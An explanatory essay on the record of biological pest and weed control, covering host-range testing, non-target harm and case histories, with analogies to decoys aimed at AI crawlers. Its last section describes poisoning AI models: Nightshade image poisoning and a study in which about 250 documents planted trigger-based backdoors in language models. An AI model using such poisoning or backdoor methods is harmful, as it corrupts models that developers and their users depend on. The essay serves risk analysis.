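Tests of this kind tend to overstate the risk, because a confined insect will accept plants it would ignore in a field. Landcare Research's *The Biological Control of Weeds Book* gives the example of the gorse spider mite, which laid eggs on dwarf beans during testing but never colonises them outdoors. In South Africa, three beetles proposed for use against weedy nightshades developed on eggplant in the laboratory. Researchers released them anyway, partly because nobody had recorded them as eggplant pests in their native range. One of the three now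 heavily damages its target weed, and Hinz and colleagues knew of only one attack on eggplant, in a private garden.

Mistakes in the other direction are rare. Of the 62 cases that Hinz and colleagues classed as unpredicted, 58 involved plants that nobody had tested. For example, a sap-sucking bug released in Australia in 1995 attacked fiddlewood, a popular ornamental tree that was not on the test list. Later surveys found the bug living on fiddlewood in its native Mexico.

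In the remaining four cases, researchers had tested the plant and wrongly judged it safe:

- A seed beetle and a gall wasp had gone through choice tests only. In the field, such an insect may become active when its usual host has no suitable pods or buds, which leaves it no choice.
- A moth released against gorse came partly from a population that nobody had tested, and it was also out of step with the gorse's season.
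- A leaf beetle fed on sunflowers after pollen from its usual host had landed on them.

None of the four significantly harmed the plants. They make up 0.3% of all releases, and each resulted from a difference between the test and the field.

It is much harder to establish how often the tests reject a safe species, because nobody releases the rejected ones. The best evidence comes from looking back at past releases. In *Successes We May Not Have Had*, Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues compared test results with field records for five insects that had successfully controlled weeds in the United States. The tests had generally been accurate or had overstated the risk, and the researchers concluded that regulators would probably refuse all five today. Five insects chosen for their success cannot give a general rate of false alarms, but they show that false alarms can block effective insects.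 Biological control has had some effect on about two thirds of targeted weeds, according to a summary by the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO).

The designer of a decoy or planted text could test it in a similar way, first on models closely related to the target, then on more distant ones, and then on harmless software, as Roh and colleagues did with one link-following program. The record of weed control suggests that choosing what to test would matter more than measuring each response precisely. However, nobody has shown that relatedness predicts vulnerability among AI models as well as it does among plants. A model can also change after the test, and relying on the old results would then repeat the mistake made with the gorse moth.

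### How the record changed as testing tightened

Until about 1960, researchers who released organisms to control weeds either did no host-range testing or checked only that the organisms would not attack crops. From 1961 to 1990 they tested more relatives of the target weed, but usually ones from the weed's home region. After 1990 they increasingly included plants native to the place of release. Hinz and colleagues, who covered 457 control organisms released up to 2008, found that direct attack on non-target plants became less common over these periods.

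| Measure | Released up to 1960 | Released 1991–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Control organisms that attacked a non-target plant | 18.2% | 9.9% |
| Releases that led to such an attack | 14.8% | 5.3% |
| Control organisms that could live on a non-target plant permanently | 12% | 1% |

The fall in the first row is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.061), but the other two meet it. The share of attacks that were predictable from earlier information also rose, from 33% in the middle period to 70% in the last.

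Better tests, stricter regulators, or both may explain the decline. Some of it may also reflect timing, since newer releases have had less time to spread and people have had less time to report damage. Hinz and colleagues left out releases after 2008 for this reason, but the same problem could affect those from the early 2000s.

Scientists began testing the natural enemies of insect pests much later than those of weeds. Van Driesche and Reardon (2004), in *Assessing Host Ranges for Parasitoids and Predators Used for Classical Biological Control*, note that the law had required some estimate of side effects from weed control organisms for many decades. People worried more about plant-eaters, which might attack crops. Hajek, Hurley and colleagues (2016), in *Exotic biological control agents*, add that early practitioners thought a wide host range was an advantage, since a control organism with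 other things to eat could survive when the pest was scarce. Australia began host-range tests for the natural enemies of insect pests only in the 1980s.

Species released against insects had worse results. Many are parasitoids, whose young grow in or on another insect and kill it. Of 313 parasitoids introduced into North America against one large group of insects, 16% attacked non-target species at least occasionally. One, a fly released against the gypsy moth, has attacked about 200 native species of moths and butterflies and reduced the populations of some. In Hawaii, 22% of 243 control organisms of all kinds had attacked non-target species by 1988. Relatedness to the pest is also a poorer guide to what a parasitoid will attack, so researchers have to test insects that share the parasitoid's habitat as well as relatives of the pest.

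Researchers have seldom measured the effects of releasing organisms to control insects and mites, so the recorded rate of population-level harm can't be compared with the rate for weed control. A world review that Hajek and colleagues cite found measured harm to native wildlife populations from only eight of the more than 2,000 organisms released against insects and mites. That is about 0.4%, half the figure for weeds.

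Parasitoids chosen more recently have had narrower host ranges. Van Driesche and Hoddle (2016), in *Non-target effects of insect biocontrol agents and trends in host specificity*, classified 158 parasitoid species introduced between 1985 and 2015 by their recorded host ranges.

| Years | Limited to one species | Limited to one genus | A whole family or wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1994 | 1% | 21% | 50% |
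| 1995–2004 | 11% | 27% | 40% |
| 2005–2015 | 8% | 60% | 12% |

Van Driesche and Hoddle could not classify 11% or 12% of the species in each decade, and the rest fell between genus and family. The table shows what these parasitoids can attack but has little information on what they did after release, so the researchers recommend comparing actual effects with the risk predicted in quarantine.

### What the missing reports mean

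Practitioners generally considered releasing insect enemies very safe until 1983, when Francis Howarth, an entomologist in Hawaii, published a paper asking whether biological control was a panacea or a Pandora's box. Daniel Simberloff and Peter Stiling argued the case further in 1996, and Svata Louda and colleagues followed in 1997 with a widely read study of the thistle seed weevil. A central complaint of the critics is that few people look for damage after a release, so a lack of recorded damage may mean only that nobody checked.

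How much this matters depends on how often people notice the damage. If a share *h* of releases do serious harm and people notice a share *d* of that harm, reviewers will find a rate of *hd*. Suckling and Sforza found 0.8%. The true rate is therefore 0.8% if people notice all serious harm, 1.6% if they notice half of it, and about 8% if they notice a tenth.

New Zealand offers a rough check, because its scientists probably survey for attacks on non-target plants more thoroughly than anyone else. Of the 50 weed control organisms released there by 2008, eight (16%) had attacked such plants. But researchers had systematically surveyed only 33 of the 50, and counting only those, the share is 24%. If reports worldwide fall short by the same proportion, the worldwide share would be about 20%, instead of the 13% that Hinz and colleagues found. Most countries survey less than New Zealand, so the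 true share may be higher still.

The practitioners reply that *d* is low for nibbled leaves but high for a collapsing population. Suckling and Sforza accept that most programmes do too little follow-up, but think it unlikely that many cases of moderate or greater harm have gone completely unobserved. Hinz and colleagues likewise believe someone would have reported major damage, especially to rare plants, in the countries most active in weed control.

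Their own review gives this reply some support. It drew on theses, unpublished reports and personal communications, and counted 60 control organisms that had attacked non-target plants, against 43 in the earlier review. Part of the increase comes from a broader definition of attack. The review found more minor damage, but every species it identified as a threat to whole plant populations was among the four already known.

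Still, harm can take a long time to notice. The thistle seed weevil reached North America in 1969, 28 years before Louda's study. The reply is also much weaker for insects than for plants. A botanist can return to a stand of cacti and count the dead ones, but few people know how common a native moth was before a parasitoid arrived. Hajek and colleagues expect closer study to reveal more harm from insect control, at least locally. They expect the same for harm from the pests, and say a fair assessment would weigh both, along with the damage from other methods, such as pesticides.

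### Indirect effects are mostly missing from the record

Almost all of these figures measure direct attacks on species other than the pest, which are off-target effects. Some indirect effects pass through the pest, and these are second-order. Others bypass it, as when a predator multiplies by eating the control organism and then eats more of its other prey. A host-range test detects neither kind of indirect effect because it tests one insect on a few plants, without the rest of the food web.

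Hinz and colleagues excluded indirect effects from their review because so few examples were on record. Suckling and Sforza tried to grade these effects separately and found four cases of moderate or major harm, two of which they considered hypothetical. In the simplest and best-supported case, other weeds replaced St John's wort after a beetle suppressed it. They also note that in at least a few cases nobody had predicted the ecological changes that followed a release. The 99% safety record therefore does not cover second-order effects.

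An indirect effect can be large even when the control organism kills very little. *Bugs scaring bugs* (Culshaw-Maurer, Sih and Rosenheim, 2020) describes tiny flies whose young develop inside the heads of fire ants. In South America the flies parasitise only about 0.24% of worker ants, while successful parasitoids usually parasitise at least 30%, and biologists at first dismissed the flies as a means of control. But when a fly appears, the ants hide or freeze in a defensive posture. A single fly can stop hundreds of them from foraging, and other ants then take the food.

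The United States has since introduced six species of these flies, but it is unclear whether they will control the fire ants. Before release, researchers checked whether the flies laid eggs in other ants and whether they hovered over them, because hovering alone is enough to change an ant's behaviour. Similarly, if an AI intruder starts avoiding anything that resembles a decoy, a test that counts only captured intruders will miss the change.

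A control organism's failure to reduce the pest may be one warning sign. If the organism becomes abundant anyway, it remains a plentiful source of food for predators and parasites, which can then spread to other species. Hinz and colleagues therefore recommend that safety assessments consider whether a control organism will work.

### A method for ranking indirect risks

When Kotula, Peralta and colleagues (2021) wrote *Predicting direct and indirect non-target impacts of biocontrol agents using machine-learning approaches*, they still knew of no method for measuring and ranking indirect risks before a release. An earlier study had predicted some indirect risks from a food web, but all its data came from before the release, so nobody could check the predictions. Kotula and colleagues set out to make predictions they could check.

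In apparent competition, two species harm each other through a shared enemy. Suppose 40% of the parasitoids attacking caterpillar A grew up in caterpillar B. If B doubles in number, it should produce twice as many parasitoids, and attacks on A should rise by 40%, even if A and B never meet.

The data came from native forest and pine plantations in New Zealand. At 16 training sites, the team collected caterpillars over two summers and reared them to see which parasitoids emerged. They did the same at 32 test sites, twice early in one summer and twice later. Between the early and late collections, they had half of the plantation test sites sprayed with a pesticide that kills only caterpillars, to produce a large change in their numbers.

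They then used two machine-learning methods to predict which parasitoids would attack which caterpillars at the test sites, from inputs including body size, time of year, breadth of diet and evolutionary relationships. The first, a random forest, uses many decision trees to find combinations of traits that make an attack likely. The second, *k*-nearest neighbours, predicts attacks on the basis that similar parasitoids attack similar hosts, much as a film service recommends what similar customers watched. Finally, the team combined the predicted attacks with the observed changes in caterpillar numbers to forecast how heavily parasitoids would attack each species later in the summer.

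| Method | Variation explained in direct attacks | Variation explained in later parasitism |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | At least 34% | 15.5% |
| *k*-nearest neighbours | No useful prediction | 9.2% |

Both forecasts of later parasitism were better than chance but left most of the variation unexplained. Kotula and colleagues suggest using the method to rank species from low to high risk. As a rough guide, if the data followed a bell curve, a forecast that explains 15.5% of the variation would put two randomly chosen species in the right order about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

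In the 20 cases where both methods could be compared with a forecast based on directly observed attacks, none of the three reliably predicted later parasitism. A sample this small could easily miss a real effect, but it gives no sign that better knowledge of the links would have solved the problem.

Predictions of direct attack were about as good when the training data came from the other type of forest, which is encouraging for forecasting releases in new places. However, the two forests share many species, and earlier research found it difficult to predict the links in one habitat from those in a very different one.

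A real release would probably be harder to forecast. A newly arrived control organism has no evolutionary history with the native species, and traits seem to predict the interactions of foreign species less well. The forecasts were also limited to rates of attack and did not cover whether any population would shrink as a result, although earlier work in the same forests had some success predicting that. They covered only one kind of indirect effect, so the method could not have predicted that fire ants would stop foraging, or that new weeds would replace St John's wort.

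## Case histories of releases that set off a chain of effects

Some releases have set off longer chains of effects than the one in the New Zealand forests, and ecologists have traced a few closely enough to establish what people knew beforehand and what went wrong. There was a failure of knowledge when nobody knew the fact that mattered, a failure of values when people knew it but gave the harm little weight, and a failure of monitoring when harm went on for years before anyone looked for it. Most of the well-known cases involve more than one of these failures.

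### Gall flies, deer mice and hantavirus

Spotted knapweed, a Eurasian plant, has taken over large areas of dry grassland in western North America. In the early 1970s, biologists released two species of gall fly to control it. The flies lay their eggs in the plant's young flower heads, which form woody galls around the larvae and produce less seed. The flies' host range was excellent, since more than thirty years later they still attacked only their two targets, spotted knapweed and the related diffuse knapweed.

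The flies were much less effective at controlling the weeds. Spotted knapweed produces more seed than it needs to maintain its numbers, so it kept spreading despite the losses. The flies multiplied with it and reached densities hundreds to thousands of times higher than in their native range. Their larvae spend the winter in the dead flower heads, where mice can easily find them when other food is scarce.

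The first sign of this came in 1993, about two decades after the release, when rodents seemed to be raiding the flower heads. *Deer mouse predation on the biological control agent, Urophora spp* reports that all 19 deer mice examined in a small follow-up had eaten the larvae. Later work found that larvae made up at least half of the mice's diet in most months, and 85% in the hardest part of the winter. Deer mice are also the main carriers of Sin Nombre virus, a hantavirus. It causes a lung disease that kills more than a third of the people who develop it.

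*Biological control agents elevate hantavirus by subsidizing deer mouse populations* (Pearson and Callaway, 2006) tested whether the extra food meant more infected mice. At each of eight grassland sites in western Montana, the team compared one plot where knapweed covered less than 2% of the ground with two where it covered more than 20%. They set 100 traps in each one-hectare plot for four days each spring from 2001 to 2003. They tested the mice for antibodies to the virus, which indicate a past or present infection, and analysed 694 adults that had lived through the winter.

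In 2002 and 2003, deer mice were about twice as abundant on plots with a lot of knapweed, and mice with antibodies were more than three times as abundant. In 2001, the plots had similar numbers of mice. The previous spring had been exceptionally dry, so many knapweed plants had not flowered and the number of larvae had fallen by 70%. Knapweed still covered about as much ground in 2001 as in the next two years, which suggests that the mice were responding to the larvae and not to the plants.

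The evidence is weaker for the virus than for the mice. The difference in the number of infected mice only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.049), and the drought had no clear effect on that number. The proportion of mice with antibodies also tended to be higher on knapweed plots, but this could have been chance (*p* = 0.065). Most of the increase in infected mice came from the increase in the total number of mice.

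Places with a lot of knapweed may also differ from other places in ways that nobody measured. To address this, Pearson and Fletcher (2008) ran a five-year experiment on four plots, reported in *Mitigating exotic impacts*. In May 2000 a helicopter sprayed a randomly chosen half of each plot with a herbicide that kills knapweed. By 2001 the treated halves had 7% as many fly larvae as the untreated halves. Deer mice were about half as abundant there for more than two and a half years. Only 4% of the mice crossed the boundary between halves, so moving away doesn't explain most of the drop. The mice survived less well with so few larvae, mainly over the winter.

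A herbicide changes more than the supply of larvae, so the experiment cannot fully isolate the effect of the flies. However, grasses soon replaced the lost plant cover, and the spraying did not reduce the other insects that the mice eat. The link from flies to mice is therefore well supported. Pearson and Fletcher did not test for the virus, so the link to infected mice rests on the earlier comparison.

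Neither study measured human infections. Pearson and Callaway point out that Montana had the second-highest rate of the disease per person in the United States and knapweed grows thickest on disturbed ground near people. This makes an effect on human health plausible, but a statewide rate cannot show whether the flies contributed to it.

The host-range tests had correctly predicted which plants the flies would attack, but nobody had asked what would eat the flies if they became very abundant. A forecaster who asked this in 1970 could have confidently predicted more mice, whatever the size of the increase, because more larvae mean more food. But doctors did not recognise the lung disease until 1993, so no forecast before then could have included it. The failure was mainly due to a lack of knowledge, and poor monitoring made it worse.

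In a separate review, Pearson and Callaway concluded that a control organism's effect on its host matters at least as much as its host range. Another highly specific insect, released against a weed in Australia, may have harmed local insects through apparent competition. Carvalheiro, Buckley and Ventim (2008) linked the released insect to declines in local insect communities across 17 food webs in *Apparent competition can compromise the safety of highly specific biocontrol agents*, but they inferred the cause from the enemies that the released and local insects shared.

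The weed changed little and the chain of effects did not depend on any change in it, so the chain was not second-order in the strict sense. A forecaster who considered only the consequences of a change in the target would have missed it. An AI equivalent might be a decoy that fails to stop intruders but keeps generating false pages, which web crawlers then collect.

### The cactus moth, from Australia to Florida

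The cactus moth is one of the great successes of biological control. In the early twentieth century, American prickly pears covered about 24 million hectares of Australia, roughly the area of the United Kingdom. Half of it was so overgrown that farmers could not use it. The moth comes from South America, and its caterpillars tunnel through the plant's fleshy pads. In 1925 scientists collected caterpillars in Argentina, raised them into moths, and shipped about 3,000 of their eggs to Australia. Over the next nine years, the programme produced and distributed about 2.75 billion eggs. Dense prickly pear was still thriving along one 240-kilometre stretch of river in August 1930, but 90% of it had collapsed two years later.

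In South America, the cactus moth feeds on almost all the prickly pears available to it. But Australia has no native cacti, and in *The renowned cactus moth, Cactoblastis cactorum*, Zimmermann, Moran and Hoffmann (2000) judge the release there "rational and safe".

In 1957, biologists began releasing the same moth in the Caribbean to control native prickly pears, which ranchers and farmers on several islands regarded as weeds. Nobody contested the decision at the time. The moth reached more islands, some with human help, and turned up in Cuba in 1974 even though Cuba had decided not to import it. It appeared in Florida in 1989 and now attacks all six of the state's native prickly pears, including the critically endangered semaphore cactus.

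There is little doubt that the moth kills these plants, because its caterpillars live inside them. How it reached Florida is less certain. Some biologists think it flew or was carried by the wind, but Zimmermann and colleagues doubt that it simply flew from Cuba, where it was common only in an area about 800 kilometres from the Florida Keys. It may also have arrived through the plant trade. In the 1980s, more than 300,000 prickly pears a year entered Miami from the Dominican Republic, and inspectors intercepted the caterpillars 13 times between 1981 and 1986. Later genetic work suggests that the moth arrived more than once, so both explanations may be right.

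The size of the harm is also uncertain. Prickly pears in Florida are more likely to die the more often caterpillars attack them, but the survivors keep growing. The common species may have enough resistant plants to persist, but the semaphore cactus has far fewer plants.

In 2000, Zimmermann and colleagues predicted that the moth would almost inevitably spread through North America, and counted 79 prickly pear species at risk in Mexico and the United States. They also warned against assuming that the Australian collapse would recur there, since local climate, parasites and diseases would affect the outcome. The moth reached Texas by 2017 and spread over more than 27,000 square kilometres of the state in five years. Its spread then slowed as it entered an area with many native cactus moths, possibly because their parasitoids attack it too. The forecast was right about the direction of spread,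 but the eventual damage in Mexico remains unknown.

This was mainly a failure of values, because people knew that the moth ate many kinds of prickly pear but did not think native cacti were worth protecting. They also considered the islands separately from the mainland. They would have learned nothing they needed from a host-range test in 1957. Biologists have since proposed releasing a South American wasp to control the moth, but as of December 2024 US regulators had not yet approved it.

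### The cane toad and the animals that ate it

In 1935, sugar researchers in Queensland brought about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii to control native beetles, whose grubs eat the roots of sugar cane. They bred the toads and released the young. Cane toads, which come from Central and South America, had a good reputation among sugar growers in Puerto Rico, but the researchers had not tested whether they would reduce the Australian beetles. The toads failed to do so because the grubs live underground and the adult beetles spend much of their time up in the cane or in trees, out of reach.

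Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, warned that the cane toad might become as great a pest as the rabbit or the prickly pear. Australia's federal government paused releases, then allowed them to resume in 1936. Froggatt was worried about what the toads would eat, but they have done the most harm by poisoning their predators.

Cane toads are poisonous at every stage of life, and Australia has no native toads, so its predators had no experience of this kind of poison. Many large lizards, freshwater crocodiles and northern quolls (cat-sized marsupial hunters) die after attacking a toad. At some sites in northern Australia, monitor lizards declined by more than 80% after the toads arrived.

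The losses then affected the animals that monitors eat. At sites that the ecologist Sean Doody and colleagues studied, monitors dug up about a fifth of pig-nosed turtle nests before the toads came and almost none afterwards. Doody's group also found that crimson finches raised more young and that some smaller reptiles became more common.

The evidence for the first link is strong. Toads have advanced across the continent at a fairly predictable pace, so ecologists could count predators at a site before the toads arrived and again afterwards. They have also found dead predators with toads in their mouths or stomachs. The effects on prey are harder to establish, because rainfall and fire also change from year to year, but their timing is consistent with the toads being the cause.

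Once ecologists knew that monitor lizards were dying, they could predict that the lizards' prey would benefit. Other fears proved exaggerated. In 2010 the biologist Rick Shine reviewed the evidence and found that cane toads did their main damage by poisoning large predators, while competition with native frogs seemed to matter much less. People can therefore predict serious harm correctly and still be wrong about how it will happen.

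The first failure came from missing knowledge that would have been easy to get. A feeding trial and some observation of where the beetles live would have suggested that the toads were unlikely to work. Offering dead toads to a few captive predators would have revealed the larger danger. Values also contributed to the failure, because the government overrode a clear warning.

### The tamarisk beetle and the willow flycatcher

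The tamarisk beetle did harm by succeeding at what it was released to do. Tamarisks are Eurasian shrubs that crowd riverbanks in the American West, where they have replaced many native willows and cottonwoods. After years of testing, the US Department of Agriculture released leaf-eating beetles in the open in 2001. The beetles stripped the leaves from tamarisks over long stretches of river.

By then, an endangered bird, the southwestern willow flycatcher, had come to depend partly on the weed. It traditionally nests in willows, but it also uses tamarisks where willows have disappeared. The US Fish and Wildlife Service raised this as an objection before the release, and the two agencies agreed to keep releases at least 200 miles from places where flycatchers nested in tamarisk. They also expected day length to limit the beetles' spread south, because the beetles become dormant when days shorten,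 and southern summer days were short enough to trigger dormancy too early.

Neither safeguard lasted. In 2006, people released beetles near St George in southern Utah, close to nesting flycatchers. Within about a decade of the first releases, southern populations had evolved to respond to shorter days, which let them stay active longer and move into Arizona. In 2008, beetles stripped tamarisks around St George while flycatchers were nesting in them. When the trees lose their leaves, the nests lose their shade and are easier for predators to find. In 2010, after conservation groups sued, the Department of Agriculture ended its release programme in 13 states, but the beetles already there kept spreading.

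Biologists watched the shrubs lose their leaves around active nests, so this part of the chain is well established. The effect on the flycatcher population is much harder to measure because dams, drought and fire also change the vegetation along rivers. The birds may eventually be better off if willows grow back, but many dammed rivers no longer flood the way young willows need.

This is the clearest example of a second-order effect among these cases, because the harm comes from the decline of the target itself. Something similar could happen with AI if website owners filled an unwelcome crawler's collection with false pages. Historians who relied on that collection would lose a useful archive.

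Forecasters had correctly identified the bystander and the route by which the release could affect it. But they wrongly treated the beetle's response to day length as fixed, and they relied on a buffer zone that other people could breach. The case was partly a failure of knowledge and partly a dispute about values, since two agencies with different duties disagreed about how much risk to the bird was acceptable.

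### Two harms that people could see coming

In 1969, biologists released the thistle seed weevil in Montana and Virginia to control musk thistle, a European weed of pastures. European records already showed that the weevil fed on several kinds of thistle, including relatives of native American ones. But few people in the 1960s saw much value in native thistles, which many farmers also regarded as weeds. Some biologists also expected the weevil to prefer musk thistle and mostly leave the others alone.

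Svata Louda's group found that native thistles in Nebraska produced far fewer seeds where weevils were abundant. Native flies whose young feed in the same flower heads were also scarcer there, and the weevils may have reduced them by taking their food. Because the group compared places with more and fewer weevils, the evidence for harm to thistle seeds is stronger than for harm to the flies. The main failure was in the values behind the release, and slow monitoring made it worse.

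The rosy wolfsnail is a predatory snail from the southeastern United States. Officials released it in Hawaii in 1955 to control the giant African snail, a crop pest, and later on other Pacific islands. It hunts many species, so there was little doubt that it would eat native snails too. Officials introduced it to Moorea, in French Polynesia, in 1977. Within about ten years, all the island's native *Partula* tree snails had disappeared from the wild.

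The causal evidence is unusually good because the biologists Bryan Clarke, James Murray and Michael Johnson were already studying the tree snails, and could track the native species vanishing as the wolfsnail spread across the island. Their monitoring gave zoos enough warning to save some species in captivity, but nobody had a way to stop the wolfsnail. There is little evidence that it ever controlled the giant African snail. The people who released it on Moorea in 1977 had little excuse for not knowing the risks, because they could draw on more than twenty years of experience from Hawaii.

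### A pest that evolved resistance

The Argentine stem weevil damages ryegrass, New Zealand's most valuable plant, and in the 1980s it cost farmers between 74 and 251 million New Zealand dollars a year. In 1991, scientists introduced a South American parasitoid wasp that lays its eggs in adult weevils. The wasp attacked as many as 80% to 90% of the weevils in the early years, but its success then began to decline.

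In *Intensified agriculture favors evolved resistance to biological control* (2017), Tomasetto, Tylianakis and colleagues analysed 21 years of records from 196 sites. The share of weevils parasitised by the wasp had fallen by 44%, and the weevil was again causing damage worth about 160 million dollars a year. Scientists had released the wasp in different places in different years, but in each place the decline began about seven years, or 14 weevil generations, after the wasp arrived. Neither climate nor the number of wasps released explained the pattern. A later analysis, *Breakdown in classical biological control of Argentine stem weevil* (2018), found a one-year lag between regions, so the timing was not perfectly uniform.

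The weevil's resistance to the parasitoid wasp seems to depend on the type of grass. In *Apparent Acquired Resistance by a Weevil to Its Parasitoid*, Goldson and Tomasetto (2016) caged weevils and wasps with different grasses and compared the results with earlier laboratory tests.

| Grass in the cage | Weevils parasitised, earlier tests | Weevils parasitised, recent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Perennial ryegrass | 74% | 39% |
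| Hybrid ryegrass | 73% | 45% |
| Italian ryegrass | 70% | 73% |

The wasps can still attack weevils as well as before, since they do so on Italian ryegrass, but most New Zealand pasture is perennial ryegrass. The weevils may have evolved a way to avoid attack that works only on some grasses, but nobody has identified it. One idea was that the weevils drop off upright leaves when a wasp appears, but laying the grass flat in the cages made no significant difference.

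The evidence for evolution is strong but indirect. In a 2003 cage test on perennial ryegrass, wasps still parasitised 94% of the weevils, even though the field decline should by then have been under way for about five years where the wasp was released first. Those weevils may have come from somewhere else, but genetic evidence would be more convincing than comparisons between old and new experiments.

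Before this case, biologists knew of few if any pests that had evolved resistance to an introduced parasitoid or predator. Tomasetto and colleagues note that time and money are spent on testing before release on the assumption that rapid resistance is unlikely. A forecaster who relied on past cases would reasonably have given rapid resistance a very low probability.

But some reasons to expect trouble were visible in advance. The founding population was only 132 wasps, and they reproduce asexually, so they had little genetic variation with which to respond. The weevils reproduce sexually twice a year. Goldson, Barker and colleagues (2020), in *Severe Insect Pest Impacts on New Zealand Pasture*, add that the pastures contain very few plant species and few other natural enemies. Almost every weevil therefore faced the same intense pressure, with few places to escape it. The model in *Asymmetry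 in reproduction strategies drives evolution of resistance in biological control systems* supports this account, but there were no data for setting its evolutionary parameters, and it gives the wasp no genetic variation.

Resistance is a second-order effect because it comes from the target's response. The failure here was a lack of knowledge, and good monitoring detected the resistance but could not stop it. The same reasoning suggests that using one kind of decoy everywhere would put all AI attackers under the same pressure to get past it.

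### Sorting the failures

The table gives a judgement of the main failure in each case and of where the chain began.

| Case | Where the chain began | Main failure | What made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gall flies | The flies became food | Knowledge: nobody asked what would eat them | Monitoring: about twenty years before anyone noticed |
| Cactus moth | The moth attacked native cacti | Values: people saw native cacti as weeds | Knowledge: little attention to how it might reach the mainland |
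| Cane toad | The toads poisoned predators | Knowledge: no adequate trials | Values: the government overrode a warning |
| Tamarisk beetle | The target declined | Knowledge: biologists treated a trait as fixed | Values: agencies disagreed about acceptable risk |
| Thistle weevil | The weevil attacked native thistles | Values: native thistles counted for little | Monitoring: decades before the harm was widely known |
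| Rosy wolfsnail | The wolfsnail ate native snails | Values: officials accepted or ignored the risk | No way to remove it |
| Stem weevil | The target evolved | Knowledge: resistance seemed very unlikely | Uniform pasture and few other enemies |

The chain ran through a change in the target in only two of the seven cases, the tamarisk beetle and the stem weevil. In the other five, it began with an interaction between the control organism and other species. Anyone looking for the consequences of a release therefore has to study the released organism as well as the pest.

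Different failures called for different remedies. Better tests could have prevented the release of the cane toad, but they would have made little difference to the cactus moth, whose diet was already known. In the moth's case, someone needed the right to object on behalf of native cacti and places outside the islands. Monitoring helped most where people could still act on what they found. On Moorea it gave zoos time to rescue some snails, while in New Zealand it mainly documented a loss.

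These seven cases cannot give a failure rate, because they became famous only after something went wrong and somebody studied it. A failure rate has to come from reviews that also count uneventful releases, such as the reviews of weed control. The cases also cannot show which type of failure is most common, since failures of monitoring are the most likely to stay hidden.

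## Experiments on poisoning and misleading a single AI system

Unlike ecologists, AI researchers can compare a manipulated system with an untouched copy. Each experiment below had an intended effect, so researchers can check how much else changed. Most of the surprises were off-target effects on other behaviours of the same model. Only a few experiments ran long enough for second-order effects to appear.

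### Poisoned images

An image model learns what a word means from captioned pictures. Nightshade, a poisoning tool for artists, gives pictures of dogs the hidden features of something else, such as cats. A model trained on enough of them then draws a cat when someone asks for a dog. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested the tool on four models, one trained from scratch on a million images and three existing ones updated with 100,000 new images each. Fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a concept in Stable Diffusion XL, a leading image model at the time. So few are enough because even a common word accounts for little of the training data; "dog" goes with only about 0.1% of the pictures in large public collections.

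Shan and colleagues then asked the poisoned model for pictures of concepts that the poisoning had not targeted. The damage was smaller for concepts farther from the targeted one in the model's internal representation, which places similar meanings close together. The table gives the share of pictures that a separate program classified as something other than what was requested.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | Wrong pictures, 100 poisoned images | Wrong pictures, 300 poisoned images |
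|---|---|---|---|
| The concept itself | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The last row shows no damage, because the unpoisoned models also got up to 8% of pictures wrong. But across the 70 nearest concepts, the poisoned models got an average of 35% of pictures wrong with 100 poisoned images and 64% with 300. Tripling the number of poisoned images therefore raised the error rate by 29 percentage points for nearby concepts, but by only 12 for the targeted concept. Shan and colleagues consider this spread a strength, because users can't avoid the poison by asking for a related concept such as "puppy".

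The map did not show every connection. "Fantasy art" and "dragon" lie far apart on it, but poisoning "fantasy art" also damaged images of dragons. It damaged images in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist whose name had not been poisoned, but not images in the style of Van Gogh.

Shan and colleagues also suspected that many separate poisonings might add up, since each one slightly disturbs the general features that a model draws first. They poisoned up to 1,000 concepts with 100 images each. On a standard quality score, where lower is better, the clean model scored 15.0 and random noise 49.4. The model scored 28.5 with 100 poisoned concepts, 39.6 with 250 and 47.4 with 500. Requests for "a person" or "seashell", which they had not targeted, eventually produced something like noise. They still called the result surprising and left its cause to future work.

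Damage on this scale took 25,000 poisoned images, 100 for each of 250 concepts, which is far more than a single attack needs. The standard set-up has 100,000 clean images. But no single person would decide on the total number of poisoned images. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, and each of them can choose a different concept.

### How much poison a model needs

The figure of 100 images depends on the size of the training set. In the model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed rose with the number of clean images of related things, staying at about 2% of it. If that proportion held in a much larger collection, poisoning a concept with 240,000 clean images would take about 4,800 poisoned ones.

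*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found a different pattern in language models. The researchers trained models from scratch and planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Someone extrapolating from Nightshade would have expected the largest models to need about 20 times as many poisoned documents.

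The difference may arise because every clean picture of a dog counteracts a poisoned one, while ordinary text rarely contains a backdoor's trigger and so does little to counteract the poison. If so, the fixed number may not apply to poison that contradicts something a model sees often. Anthropic also describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviour they triggered as low-stakes, and the largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading models.

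If the same 250 pages can compromise models of very different sizes, more bystanders are at risk, because pages planted for one developer's crawler could affect every developer who collects them.

### A tool that removes the poison

Shan and colleagues tried to filter out their own altered images. Their best filters caught 47% of them while also discarding 10% of clean images. Two years later, researchers introduced LightShed, which detects Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy. LightShed learns to recognize the alterations from publicly available examples, so the release of Nightshade helped make the countermeasure possible.

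LightShed is a second-order effect because it is a response to what Nightshade does to models. Shan and colleagues foresaw that somebody might detect the altered images, but argued that artists would still benefit because a developer who discards the images is not training on them. LightShed undermines this argument because it also removes the alteration, which leaves a clean image to train on. Its makers share the code only for research, so it shows that AI developers could clean images this way, but not that any have done so.

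### Narrow training, broad change

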